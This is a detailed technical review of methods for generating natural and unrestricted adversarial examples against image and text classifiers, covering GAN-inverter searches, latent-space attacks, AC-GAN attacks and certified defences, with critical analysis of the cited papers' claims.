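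As an invented example, suppose a code has only two numbers, x is an image of a 7, and I(x) = (0.50, 0.20). The classifier labels a generated image "7" if the first number in its code is at most 1.50, and "1" if it is higher. The nearest code that changes the label is then just past (1.50, 0.20), at a distance of just over 1.00 from I(x).

With Δr = 0.01 and N = 100, the first 100 steps find nothing, because no shift shorter than 1.00 reaches the boundary. In step 101, most of the shifts point the wrong way, but about three in a hundred cross the boundary. One of them might be (1.002, 0.05), which leads to the code (1.502, 0.25), at a distance of 1.003 from the original code. The search returns the image generated from this new code after 10,100 queries.

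For their image examples, Zhao and colleagues used the same step of 0.01 but drew 5,000 samples per step. The average distance of their adversaries for a random forest on MNIST was 1.24. Reaching that distance takes 1.24 / 0.01 = 124 steps, or 620,000 queries for one digit. This is tolerable for an attacker who owns the classifier and can run small pictures through it in large batches. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) gives the price of a query to Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service, as $0.001. At that price, one adversarial digit would cost $620.

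Even 5,000 samples per step are few in 64 dimensions. A random shift quite often points roughly towards the boundary in two dimensions, but almost never in 64. Even the best of 5,000 random shifts typically moves only about 43 per cent of its length straight towards a given flat boundary. By a rough calculation, the search would first cross such a boundary at about twice the shortest distance to it, so a reported 1.24 could mean that the nearest adversary is only about 0.6 away. Real boundaries curve, so the factor could be larger or smaller. If it is similar for different classifiers, their distances can still be compared, but they aren't reliable as absolute measures.

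### Hybrid shrinking search

Hybrid shrinking search starts with a wide range of distances from the original code, between 0 and an upper limit, and narrows it. If any of the N sampled codes changes the label, the distance of the closest one becomes the new upper limit and the lower limit returns to 0. If none does, the lower limit moves halfway towards the upper one, so the next N samples cover a narrower range more densely. The search stops once the range is narrower than Δr.

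In the example, with an upper limit of 4 and 100 samples per draw, the search might begin like this:

| Draw | Lengths tried | Closest code that changes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 0 to 1.30 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0 to 1.12 | none |
| 4 | 0.56 to 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 to 1.07 | none |
| 6 | 0.54 to 1.07 | none |
| 7 | 0.80 to 1.07 | 1.03 |

After 700 queries, the search is within 0.03 of the best answer. If it found nothing closer, seven more draws would narrow the range to less than 0.01.

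A second phase then looks for closer adversaries that the wide draws missed. It draws N samples at distances up to 0.01 below the current best. If it finds an adversary, it continues from there, and otherwise it moves inwards by another 0.01. It stops after a set number of rounds in a row without finding an adversary.

Zhao and colleagues report that hybrid search was about four times as fast as iterative search, with similar results, and they used it to measure distances. If the speedup comes entirely from making fewer queries, a digit at a distance of 1.24 would take about 155,000 queries, which would still cost $155 at Clarifai's price.

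Hybrid search is faster because it relies on the assumption that adversarial codes become more common farther from I(x). It could miss a small pocket of them close to I(x), because its early draws spread their samples over a wide range. Iterative search is more likely to find such a pocket because it tests every distance with the full 5,000 samples.

### Whether the search is guaranteed to succeed

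Zhao and colleagues say that both algorithms are "guaranteed to find an adversary", though not necessarily the nearest one. This is true only if the generator can produce an adversary. If the GAN had trained only on sevens and the classifier correctly labeled every image the GAN could generate, iterative search would widen its radius forever, because it has no stopping rule.

Hybrid search needs a stronger condition, because it never searches beyond its initial upper limit. If no code within that limit changes the label, or if the random draws miss every code that does, the algorithm returns no adversarial example.

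If the GAN was trained on all ten digits, iterative search is almost certain to finish, because codes far enough from that of a 7 produce other digits. But the classifier f may label those digits correctly, so the change of label that ends the search may not be an error.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small shifts keep the digit the same, and that large shifts may change it. They add that FGSM has the same problem when ε is large. The comparison is only partly fair, because an FGSM attacker can choose an ε small enough to keep the digit legible, whereas the inverter search continues until the classifier's label changes. An attacker could cap the search radius, but some searches would then fail.

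### The reconstruction gap

The search starts from G(I(x)), the generator's copy of x, which is never quite the same as x. If f labels x as 7 but the copy as 1, the unshifted code I(x) already meets the definition of an adversary, at a distance of zero. Iterative search would then almost certainly stop at its first step, after shifts of less than 0.01.

Such a picture shows that f is sensitive to whatever the copy changed, but the search contributed nothing. The picture also lowers the average distance, which makes the classifier look more fragile than it is. Zhao and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

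One remedy is to discard pictures whose label changes when the GAN copies them. Na and colleagues, who attack face-recognition models, tested only pictures that got the same label as their copies, so their results apply only to faces that the GAN copies well enough. Another remedy would be to compare each new label with the copy's label, f(G(I(x))). This keeps every picture but measures robustness around the copy instead of around x.

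The gap matters even with a much better encoder than the one for MNIST. In *Latent Transfer Attack*, Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) ran photographs through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, without changing the codes. On average, classifiers got 10.2 per cent of the copies wrong. They may have made some of these mistakes on the originals too, so the effect of the gap could be smaller.

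Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning the inverter's code while keeping the GAN fixed could improve their adversarial examples, though they give no figures. The natural way to do this is to start from I(x) and adjust z by gradient steps to reduce ‖G(z) − x‖. This corrects the inverter's errors but not the generator's. A code has only 64 numbers, so many digits have no code that reproduces them exactly.

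### GAN inversion since 2017

Researchers now call this task GAN inversion, and mostly use it to edit photographs. *GAN Inversion* (2021) distinguishes three approaches. An encoder, like the inverter, produces a code in a single pass. Optimisation searches for each picture's code separately by minimising the difference between G(z) and x. A hybrid approach starts from an encoder's code and refines it by optimisation, as Zhao and colleagues did.

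None of these approaches was new in 2017. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, IcGAN already had encoders for this purpose in 2016, and iGAN combined a predictor with optimisation in the same year. The generators, especially the StyleGAN series, and the encoders built for them have improved most. Chen and colleagues note that encoders are faster than optimisation but copy the image less accurately.

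A latent code that reproduces an image more closely can be a worse starting point for an attack. Na and colleagues use StyleGAN2 and represent each face by 18 × 512 = 9,216 numbers. To find these numbers, they chose pSp, an encoder that other researchers had already trained for StyleGAN, over optimisation, which can severely overfit and make the attack fail. With thousands of numbers to adjust, optimisation can match the pixels using a code unlike those of ordinary faces, and small changes to that code may not produce believable faces. The second term of the inverter's loss is meant to prevent the same problem.

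Their attack also reverses the direction of the search. To make a model identify person A as person B, it starts from the code of a photograph of B and moves towards the code of A, keeping only codes that the model still labels "B". At each stage it estimates the direction of the boundary from the labels of nearby samples, which is far more efficient than drawing shifts at random. Na and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 queries per picture. Every picture the attack keeps already has the target label, so its success depends on how close the picture gets to A.

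Na and colleagues compared their method with HopSkipJump, the pixel attack from which they adapted the search, on a model that classifies faces by gender. On a measure of face similarity, their method scored 0.769 after 500 queries and HopSkipJump scored 0.546. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump led by 0.886 to 0.828. But they compared HopSkipJump's images with the original photograph, and their own with the GAN's copy of it. Their method's scores therefore leave out the reconstruction gap, so its early lead is probably smaller than it looks.

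### Latent Transfer Attack: an encoder in place of the inverter

Chen and colleagues report that interest in GAN inversion has declined every year as diffusion models have improved. A diffusion model creates a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Latent diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion do this on compressed codes, so they come with an encoder that turns pictures into codes and a decoder that turns codes back into pictures. An attacker can download both instead of training a GAN and an inverter.

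*Latent Transfer Attack*, from March 2026, does this with the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion v1.5, and leaves their weights unchanged. It uses no GAN and does not run the diffusion process at all. The attack encodes a photograph x as z₀ = Enc(x), then adjusts the code z by gradient steps to minimise

−E[L(f(t(Dec(z))), y)] + 10 · average over pixels of max(0, |x′ − x| − ε)

where f is a surrogate classifier, y is the photograph's label, L is the classification loss and x′ = Dec(z) is the altered picture. The first term pushes f towards a wrong label. Each of the 150 steps averages it over four random ways t of resizing and cropping the picture, so that the attack does not depend on one exact size. The second term penalises pixel changes larger than ε, which is 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the difference between z and z₀ slightly, to remove small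 artefacts.

Unlike the search by Zhao and colleagues, this attack uses gradients and does not look for the nearest adversarial example. It never queries the target and relies on transfer from the surrogate. Shaar and colleagues tested it on 1,000 photographs against five defences and nine classifiers, one of which was the surrogate. The table gives its success rates in per cent, with the best rival attack's average in brackets. The last column gives the typical root-mean-square pixel change on the 0 to 255 scale, converted from the paper's image-quality measure.

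| Surrogate | Nine classifiers | Four transformers among them | Five defences | Pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 (83.4) | 86.5 (72.8) | 70.8 (47.9) | 20 |
| ResNet-152 | 92.4 (90.6) | 91.7 (82.5) | 74.0 (53.5) | 20 |
| VGG-16 | 98.4 (79.3) | 97.2 (63.8) | 87.5 (53.2) | 29 |

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the lead comes entirely from results on the transformers. At least one rival did better on each of the other four convolutional networks.

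The last column casts doubt on the comparison. The root-mean-square change cannot exceed 16 if no pixel changes by more than 16, so many of these pictures must break the limit. For the six competing methods that alter pixels directly, the root-mean-square change is about 10 to 15. The penalty is too weak to enforce the limit. If every pixel exceeded it by 5 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty would be only 0.2, and the attack could easily gain more than that by making the classifier more wrong. Shaar and colleagues found that success rates hardly changed when they varied ε from 4 to 32.

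Much of the pixel change comes from the reconstruction gap. Encoding and decoding a photograph changes it by about 13 even without an attack.

Shaar and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to smooth, low-frequency perturbations, which they say exploit features that different architectures share. Their perturbations are smoother than those of rival methods. But stronger blurring of the code reduced the average success rate from 97.8 to 82.3 per cent, which would be unexpected if smoothness were the main cause. Blurring also makes the perturbation smaller. Perturbation size may explain much of the result, since the largest perturbations, with VGG-16, also gave the highest success rates.

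The claim of state-of-the-art transfer is also doubtful. The rivals tested did not include the iterative attack OPS. With the same surrogate (ResNet-50) and nominal limit, OPS had higher averages on the same four transformers and on five defences in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues.

People usually notice the attack's changes, even though it works through a generative model's latent space. In one study, eight participants viewed single pictures and judged whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5 per cent of unaltered photographs to be original, but only 19.0 per cent of the attack's pictures. The figure was 19.2 per cent for GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, and 57.0 per cent for DiffAttack, which uses a diffusion model but transferred much less well. The attack is also slow, taking 38 seconds per picture compared with half a second for GI-FGSM.

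### Adding only the difference

There is a simple way to avoid most of the reconstruction gap. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, keep the original picture and add only what changes between two generated ones:

x′ = x + G(z) − G(z₀)

where z₀ is the encoder's code for x and G is the decoder. Suppose a pixel of x is 0.60, its copy is 0.52, and the picture from the shifted code has 0.55. The inverter method would output 0.55, while this formula gives 0.60 + 0.03 = 0.63. When z = z₀, the result is exactly x, so the search starts from the real photograph and cannot succeed merely because the copy is bad.

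Khine and colleagues report that after 5,000 queries their pictures scored above 0.99 on structural similarity, where 1 means identical. The drawback is that the decoder no longer produces x′ itself. If the copy G(z₀) is slightly misaligned with x, the added difference may leave faint outlines that don't match the picture.

They also claim that the formula roughly doubles the number of dimensions the attack can search. They prove that if codes have k numbers, the differences between all possible pairs of generated pictures can fill up to 2k dimensions. But in an attack on one photograph, z₀ is fixed and only z varies. Subtracting the same picture G(z₀) every time shifts the set of possible results without adding dimensions, so the search still has at most k. The formula's real advantage is probably that it removes the reconstruction error.

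## What inverter-made images showed about classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tried the inverter method on handwritten digits, photographs of buildings and English sentences. They used the results mainly to compare classifiers, on the theory that the search must move further from the original to change a better classifier's answer.

### Digits, churches and towers

One of the two digit classifiers was a random forest with only five trees, which labelled 90.45 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. The other was LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, which labelled 98.71 per cent correctly. The attacked digits came from the test set, so neither the GAN nor the classifiers had trained on them.

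A simple neural network switched its classification of one digit to "2" when the bottom stroke became slightly thicker and the stroke above it thinner. LeNet classified a 5 as "3" once its vertical stroke had faded. These changes show which part of a digit the classifier relies on, which is hard to see in the speckled noise FGSM adds. But people also use the vertical stroke to distinguish a 5 from a 3, so if it fades enough, "3" is a reasonable label.

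For the photographs, Zhao and colleagues took 126,227 images of churches and as many of towers from LSUN, a large collection of scene photographs, and shrank them to 64 × 64 pixels. They attacked a basic neural network that was right 71.3 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Images that changed its answer were easy to find, because a classifier this weak is unsure about many pictures. To turn "church" into "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case changed a tree into a tower. To turn "tower" into "church", it narrowed the Eiffel Tower and changed a woman into a building. The picture in which a tree became a tower does contain a tower, so its new label is hardly an error.

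### The pilot study

Zhao and colleagues also asked people to judge altered images of 20 handwritten digits, two each of 0 to 9, with one version made to fool the random forest and another to fool LeNet. Each question received 13 responses. The judges said 88 per cent of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71 per cent of those made to fool LeNet. They picked the random forest's image as closer to the original 87 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison on LeNet, they found the inverter method's changes more natural than FGSM's 78 per cent of the time.

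If the same 13 people judged all 20 digits, each percentage is based on 260 answers, but answers about the same digit are not independent. Treating the 20 digits as the sample gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 60 to 96 per cent for the preference over FGSM, so that preference is probably real. The gap between 88 and 71 per cent could be due to chance.

The study did not ask judges to rate real MNIST digits, so it is unclear what score one would get. FGSM's result depends on ε, and the paper notes that its FGSM examples may not be representative. The biggest omission is that nobody asked the judges which digit they saw. A neat 3 made from a 5 would pass as handwritten and look more natural than a speckled 5, so judges could rate it highly even though the digit had changed.

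### Sentences and translations

Because a word can't be changed by 1 per cent as a pixel can, Zhao and colleagues represented sentences as continuous numbers, in two stages. An encoder turns a sentence into 300 numbers, and a decoder turns them back into words. A GAN then learns to generate realistic sets of 300 numbers from 100 random ones, and an inverter maps each set of 300 back to 100. To search for an adversarial sentence, the method shifts the 100 numbers, and the generator and decoder turn the result into a new sentence.

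This system was trained on sentences of up to ten words from a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The new sentences it generates are mostly fluent, but their meaning shifts from that of the original. For example, "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" produced "A man is playing an acoustic guitar" and "A man is playing with an elephant".

The three target models did textual entailment, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. The attack changed only the second sentence. One model averaged word vectors, another was an LSTM, which reads words in order, and the third was a TreeLSTM, which follows grammatical structure.

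Some of the results are clear errors. In one pair, the first sentence describes a man grilling, and the LSTM classified "The person is walking a dog" as following from it. Other results are not errors. In another pair, the first sentence describes a man walking among large trees. TreeLSTM's answer changed from neutral to contradiction when "The man is lost in the woods" became "The man is lost in a bed", and contradiction seems right. For the same pair, the paper lists the word-averaging model as wrong about the original sentence and right about the altered one, so the search counted a correction as an adversarial example.

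In a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs with four responses per question, people judged 86 per cent of the sentences made against the LSTM to be grammatical and 81 per cent to be similar to the original. The figures for TreeLSTM were 78 and 58 per cent. Low similarity is a problem because a change in meaning can change the correct answer.

The last target was Google Translate's English-to-German translation as of 15 October 2017. A translation has no class label, so Zhao and colleagues searched for sentences whose translation had a chosen property. In one test, they looked for sentences that added the word "stehen" (stand) to the German translation. They found them by changing "sitting" to "stand", which Google translated correctly, and they acknowledge that this exposes no weakness.

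Another probe looked for English sentences with two verbs that lost one in translation. The system translated "She is cooking dressed for a wedding" into the German for "She cooks for a wedding". The paper concludes that the system often dropped English "-ing" verbs, but it gives only a few examples and no error rate.

### Measuring robustness without labels

In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao and colleagues mainly propose measuring a classifier's robustness by the average distance in latent space, ‖z* − I(x)‖, that the search must move to change the label. They prefer this to pixel distance because they expect it to reflect changes in meaning. Neither the measure nor the search needs labelled data.

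They measured it on 100 digits and 1,260 sentences. The last column gives the share of inputs for which each classifier needed the largest shift of any classifier tested on the task.

| Task | Classifier | Test accuracy (%) | Average latent distance | Largest shift (% of inputs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Random forest | 90.45 | 1.24 | 22 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 98.71 | 1.61 | 78 |
| Entailment | Word averaging | 62.04 | 0.12 | 15 |
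| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60 | 0.14 | 18 |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04 | 0.26 | 66 |

In both tasks, ranking the classifiers by distance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The distances for digits cannot be compared with those for sentences because they come from different generators.

A larger test used 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in layer size, regularisation and amount of training data. Average latent distance rose with test accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that their method can evaluate classifiers automatically without labels. The survey *Adversarial Examples* later said the experiments "prove" this, but did not test it again.

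The correlation between latent distance and accuracy cannot hold for every classifier. A classifier that labels every image "7" is right about a tenth of the time, but its latent distance is infinite because its output never changes. A copy of LeNet that swaps the labels 3 and 8 has exactly the same latent distances as LeNet, but its accuracy is about 20 points lower. Latent distance measures how stable a classifier's outputs are. Stability correlates with accuracy among classifiers trained in the usual way on correct labels, but someone evaluating an unknown classifier without labels can't check that it was trained that way.

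The reconstruction gap may also explain part of the correlation, because a weak classifier is more likely to change its prediction when the GAN merely copies a digit.

The search also does not check whether a fake keeps its original class, which matters most for accurate classifiers. Every "adversary" found against a perfect digit classifier would be an image that really shows a different digit. Zhao and colleagues saw such class changes in some cases. They argue that the measure still works because accurate classifiers needed much larger changes. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but an accurate classifier's score then partly reflects how far apart the GAN places 5s and 3s.

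Software testers, who use similar searches to find a classifier's failures, have measured whether generated inputs are valid and keep their expected labels. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) relies on human judgement for this. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, used 364 human assessments to compare generators. Simple generators did well on digits, but on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, diffusion models produced up to 80 per cent more failures that were valid and kept their label.

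### Accuracy and robustness come apart

The 80 classifiers differed in ways that mostly affect accuracy, so comparing them could not show whether latent distance also correlates with resistance to ordinary attacks. Two later papers tested this.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count an image as adversarial only if its original class is still the most likely under the true data distribution. To approximate this, they trained a separate encoder and decoder for each class, since a decoder trained only on 5s is unlikely to produce a 3. They also made an artificial dataset of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, using a generator they knew exactly. The generator's input code sets each letter's position, slant, size and rotation.

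Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each one in latent space and in pixels. With more training images, test error and the success rate of the latent attacks fell together, while the success rate of PGD on the pixels barely changed. They conclude that robustness in latent space is "essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new data. A latent attack searches for a plausible image that the classifier gets wrong, so the image it finds is an ordinary test error. The relationship between test error and latent attack success was weaker on pictures of clothing, where their generators matched the data less well.

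Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models*, compared five classifiers on each of three datasets. Two of the five had trained on images with heavy random noise, which also makes a network harder to fool with small pixel changes. The latent search used gradients and a separate generative model for each class. These are their results for an ordinary classifier and a noise-trained one. Both distances are average smallest changes that alter the label, scaled by the number of pixels or of numbers in the code:

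| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Pixel distance | Latent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | ordinary | 99.2 | 0.089 | 0.330 |
| MNIST digits | noise | 99.1 | 0.170 | 0.332 |
| CelebA faces | ordinary | 97.5 | 0.0041 | 0.097 |
| CelebA faces | noise | 96.8 | 0.0143 | 0.096 |
| LSUN scenes | ordinary | 98.0 | 0.0031 | 0.106 |
| LSUN scenes | noise | 93.5 | 0.0167 | 0.098 |

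Noise training increased the pixel distance two- to fivefold but hardly affected the latent distance. The ordinary face classifier did slightly better on latent distance than the noise-trained one, even though pixel changes less than a third as large could fool it. However, the latent shifts that fooled the noise-trained classifiers changed the pixels more than those that fooled the ordinary ones.

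Latent distance also tracks accuracy better on some datasets than on others. Across the five classifiers, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.97 on CelebA, 0.63 on LSUN and 0.39 on MNIST. Five classifiers are too few to estimate a correlation reliably, and the MNIST classifiers were all within one percentage point of each other in accuracy. The networks in the 2017 experiments covered a much wider range, starting from a hidden layer of two neurons. Latent distance can probably separate a bad digit classifier from a good one, but there is little evidence that it can rank good ones.

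On MNIST, the ordinary classifier's latent distance is about 2.6 in the units of the 2017 paper, compared with LeNet's 1.61. The larger distance is unexpected, because a gradient search should find closer adversaries than random sampling. One explanation is that the separate generators kept the search from crossing into other digits, which some of LeNet's adversaries may have done. But the two GANs arrange their codes differently, and Buzhinsky and colleagues note that their MNIST shifts were large enough to leave the region where the generators had trained.

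*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) agrees that the two kinds of robustness differ. It reports that adversarial training concentrates on changes that make images less realistic and ignores adversarial examples that remain realistic.

### The distance depends on the generator

A GAN's loss depends only on which pictures the generator makes and how often, so it does not determine how far apart two pictures' codes are. For example, suppose a generator's code has two numbers, and each code is rotated around the origin by 90 degrees per unit of its length before the generator receives it. The rotated codes are still normally distributed, so the generator makes the same pictures equally often. But two pictures whose codes were (1, 0) and (2, 0), a distance of 1, now have codes 2.24 apart. Training is unlikely to produce a rotation this regular,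 but two good GANs can still give the same classifier different scores.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Metrics for Deep Generative Models* (2017) calls it "a fallacy" to assume that equal distances in latent space mean equal changes in the data. It notes that two classes can lie next to each other there, in which case a tiny shift can turn one digit into another. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) also argues that straight-line distance misleads, because latent space is effectively curved. *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017), however, found surprisingly little curvature, which would make straight-line distances roughly right, but it tested only one type of generator, a variational autoencoder, on faces and house numbers.

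More recent evidence from a GAN supports the critics. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), straight paths through the latent space of StyleGAN2 produced pictures with unrealistic artefacts, while pictures along paths that followed the features of a robust classifier changed smoothly. Measuring distance along the second kind of path might work better, but it requires a classifier that is already trustworthy, which defeats much of the purpose of evaluating classifiers without labels.

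The generator's training data also affect which weaknesses the distance can reveal. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (2024) trained StyleGAN2 on corrupted images and measured each generated image's distance in latent space from the centre of the well-classified ones. Accuracy fell faster with distance for a classifier trained on clean images than for one trained on corrupted images. Here the distance did reveal which classifier was less robust, presumably because the generator had learned to produce corrupted images. The GANs in the 2017 paper had learned to produce only ordinary digits and buildings.

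One way to avoid the problem of units is to search among generated images but measure the change in pixel values, as *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) does in its definition of "in-distribution robustness". The result still depends on which images the generator can make, but not on which code produces each image.

Researchers still use latent distance. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to latent codes, classifying many noisy versions of a code and combining the answers. This gives a radius within which no latent shift can change the smoothed classifier's answer. The radius is a lower limit on the distance to the nearest label change, whereas the random search by Zhao and colleagues gives only an upper limit. However, the radius applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original.

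## Adversarial images generated without a source image

The inverter method starts from a real image and cannot control which class the fake shows. If the generator takes the class as an input, the attacker no longer needs the real image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, by Yang Song and three colleagues, presents an attack that uses this kind of generator. The attacker sets the class to 7, for example, and searches for a generated image that the target model f gets wrong. The paper illustrates the threat with an attacker who, instead of putting stickers on an existing stop sign, manufactures a new one with a different font or size that people still read correctly.

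Song and colleagues call such images unrestricted adversarial examples. Let O be the set of images that look realistic to people, and o(x) the label that people give to x. An unrestricted adversarial example is any x in O for which

f(x) ≠ o(x)

A perturbation-based example must also lie within a distance ε of a test image that has the same true label and that f classifies correctly. Perturbation-based examples are therefore a special case of unrestricted ones.

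Under this definition, any realistic image that f misclassifies is an unrestricted adversarial example, even an ordinary photograph with no attacker involved. The definition also depends on o, which no formula can compute. With a small perturbation, the attacker can assume that the true label stays the same, but people have to check what a newly generated image shows. The idea also applies to object detectors. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) made logos that detectors mistake for traffic signs.

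### The AC-GAN attack

The generator, which comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), turns a random code z and a class y into a picture G(z, y). During training, an extra network called the auxiliary classifier, c, predicts the class of each picture, and the generator's loss falls when c predicts y. Song and colleagues trained the GAN on all the images in each dataset, including the test images, because they assume attackers can collect many pictures. The target classifiers were trained only on the training images.

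Suppose the attacker wants a picture that people read as class s and f labels t. The attack draws a random code z⁰, starts with z = z⁰ and adjusts z by gradient steps to minimise

L = −log f(t | G(z, s)) + λ₁ · (1/m) · Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0) − λ₂ · log c(s | G(z, s))

Here f(t | ·) and c(s | ·) are the probabilities that networks f and c give to labels t and s, m is the length of the code, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The fooling term is low when f gives the wrong label t a high probability. The distance term is zero when each number in the code stays within ε of its starting value. The auxiliary term is low when c still gives class s a high probability.

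In the inverter method, a short distance keeps the fake close to a given image. Here the distance term is meant to produce variety, because without it the search might reach the same picture from every starting code. It probably also makes the images more realistic by keeping the code close to those the generator trained on. Song and colleagues justify the auxiliary term by hypothesizing that c's mistakes are relatively uncorrelated with f's.

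In an invented example, a code of four numbers has moved by 0.25, 0.05, 0 and 0.30, with ε at 0.1. The excesses over ε are 0.15, 0, 0 and 0.20, which average 0.0875. With λ₁ at 100, the distance term is 8.75. If f gives t a probability of 0.2, the fooling term is 1.61. If c gives s a probability of 0.99 and λ₂ is also 100, the auxiliary term is about 1.0. The distance term is by far the largest, so the next steps will mostly move the code back towards its starting values.

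Song and colleagues used weights of 100 for both terms on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces. On MNIST they set λ₂ to zero, so the searches did not use the auxiliary classifier, although it had helped to train the generator.

Each search runs for 100 to 500 steps. If f still does not classify the image as t, the attack draws a new z⁰ and searches again, so f misclassifies every image the attack returns. For an untargeted attack, the fooling term uses the wrong label to which f currently assigns the highest probability.

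### Adding noise to the generated picture

To extend the generator's range, Song and colleagues add a small perturbation to its output:

G(z, s) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

The array τ has one number per colour value, and the attack adjusts it together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no colour value changes by more than ε_attack, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets.

This version contains ordinary perturbation attacks as a special case. In that case, the generator is a lookup table in which code 1 returns the first test image of class s, code 2 the second, and so on. If λ₁ is so large that the search cannot leave its starting code, and λ₂ is zero, the search can change only τ, the noise on one fixed test image. The resulting objective is close to that of FGSM or PGD.

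### People decide what counts as a success

Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each picture, and the majority vote became its true label. They could answer "N/A" if the picture was not legitimate or belonged to no class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6 per cent of the majority votes were correct.

The main tests used adversarially trained classifiers. The MNIST target was the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and the CelebA task was to classify faces as female or male. The attack made 100 targeted pictures for each pair of source and target classes. All figures are percentages:

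| Target model | Accuracy on real images | PGD success | Success without noise | Success with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry network | 98.4 | 10.4 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 96.3 | 59.9 | 84.2 | 91.6 |
| CelebA, ResNet | 97.3 | 20.5 | 91.1 | 86.7 |

The AC-GAN attack's success rates are all above 84 per cent, but they are calculated differently from PGD's. PGD's rate is the share of a fixed set of test images on which it causes an error. The AC-GAN attack chooses its own starting codes and discards failed searches, so its rate is the share of finished pictures that people assign to class s. A rate of 85.2 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how hard the network is to fool. Song and colleagues warn that the two attacks' rates are not directly comparable, because PGD was also untargeted and limited to small changes.

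A majority vote also hides some ambiguity. All five workers agreed on only about half of the generated pictures, though the share varied between datasets. If three workers see a 7 and two see a 1, the picture counts as a full success against a classifier that labels it a 1.

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that the classifier f is usually wrong when it disagrees with the generator. They prove that, for a random linear function, the bound on the average change in each output grows with the number of inputs. A classifier takes thousands of pixels as input, while a generator takes only a short code, so the same small shift in input should change the classifier's scores more than the generator's pixels. The human labels are much better evidence, because trained networks are neither linear nor random, and comparing two upper bounds does not show which function actually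 changes more.

### Why a certificate for a norm ball does not help

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for any image x that passes its test, f gives the same label to every image within ε of x. Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Raghunathan and colleagues and one by Kolter and Wong, with 1,000 untargeted generated pictures per digit and no added noise. The certificates guarantee that no attack limited to changes of 0.1 per pixel can succeed on more than 35.0 and 5.8 per cent of images respectively. All the generated pictures fooled the classifiers, and people confirmed the intended digit in 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of them. For pictures of 1s, the rates were only 48.3 and 57.3 per cent, perhaps because a 1 has few strokes to vary before it stops being a 1.

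The certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of existing images. Generated pictures can lie far outside those neighbourhoods, so these results do not contradict the certificates. In *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) measured the distance to training images for ten of their own generated digits, which they chose because they looked like training images. Even the closest match differed from a training image by 0.838 in L-infinity, more than eight times the certified distance. Raising the certified distance ε enough to cover such digits would not work, because changes of 0.5 can already erase a digit.

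Computing a new certificate around the generated picture would not help either, because it would prove only that f's wrong answer is stable for nearby pictures.

Song and colleagues accept that their attack does not break the defences, because it falls outside the threat the defences were built for. But it shows that a certified defence does not necessarily make a classifier safe from other kinds of attack.

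People could often spot the generated digits, though less easily than heavily perturbed ones. Song and colleagues raised PGD's perturbation limit to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, which gave it success rates of 86.0 and 83.5 per cent. Workers tried to pick out the adversarial image from a pair that included a real digit, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. They picked out the PGD images 92.9 and 87.6 per cent of the time, and the generated ones 76.8 and 78.2 per cent of the time.

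Certificates for other norms have the same limitation. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) used pictures from StyleGAN to test a classifier defended by randomised smoothing, which certifies predictions within an L2 distance. Its accuracy was 63.1 per cent on clean images, 37.8 per cent when the attack changed only fine details and 21.7 per cent when it changed the picture's style.

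### The loss of 35.2 points in transfer

Song and colleagues also tested whether their examples transferred to a certified classifier whose architecture the attacker did not know. They made pictures against the Mądry network, kept only those that people had confirmed, and gave them to Kolter and Wong's classifier. They report that its accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent on real digits to 63.0 per cent on these pictures, a loss of 35.2 percentage points.

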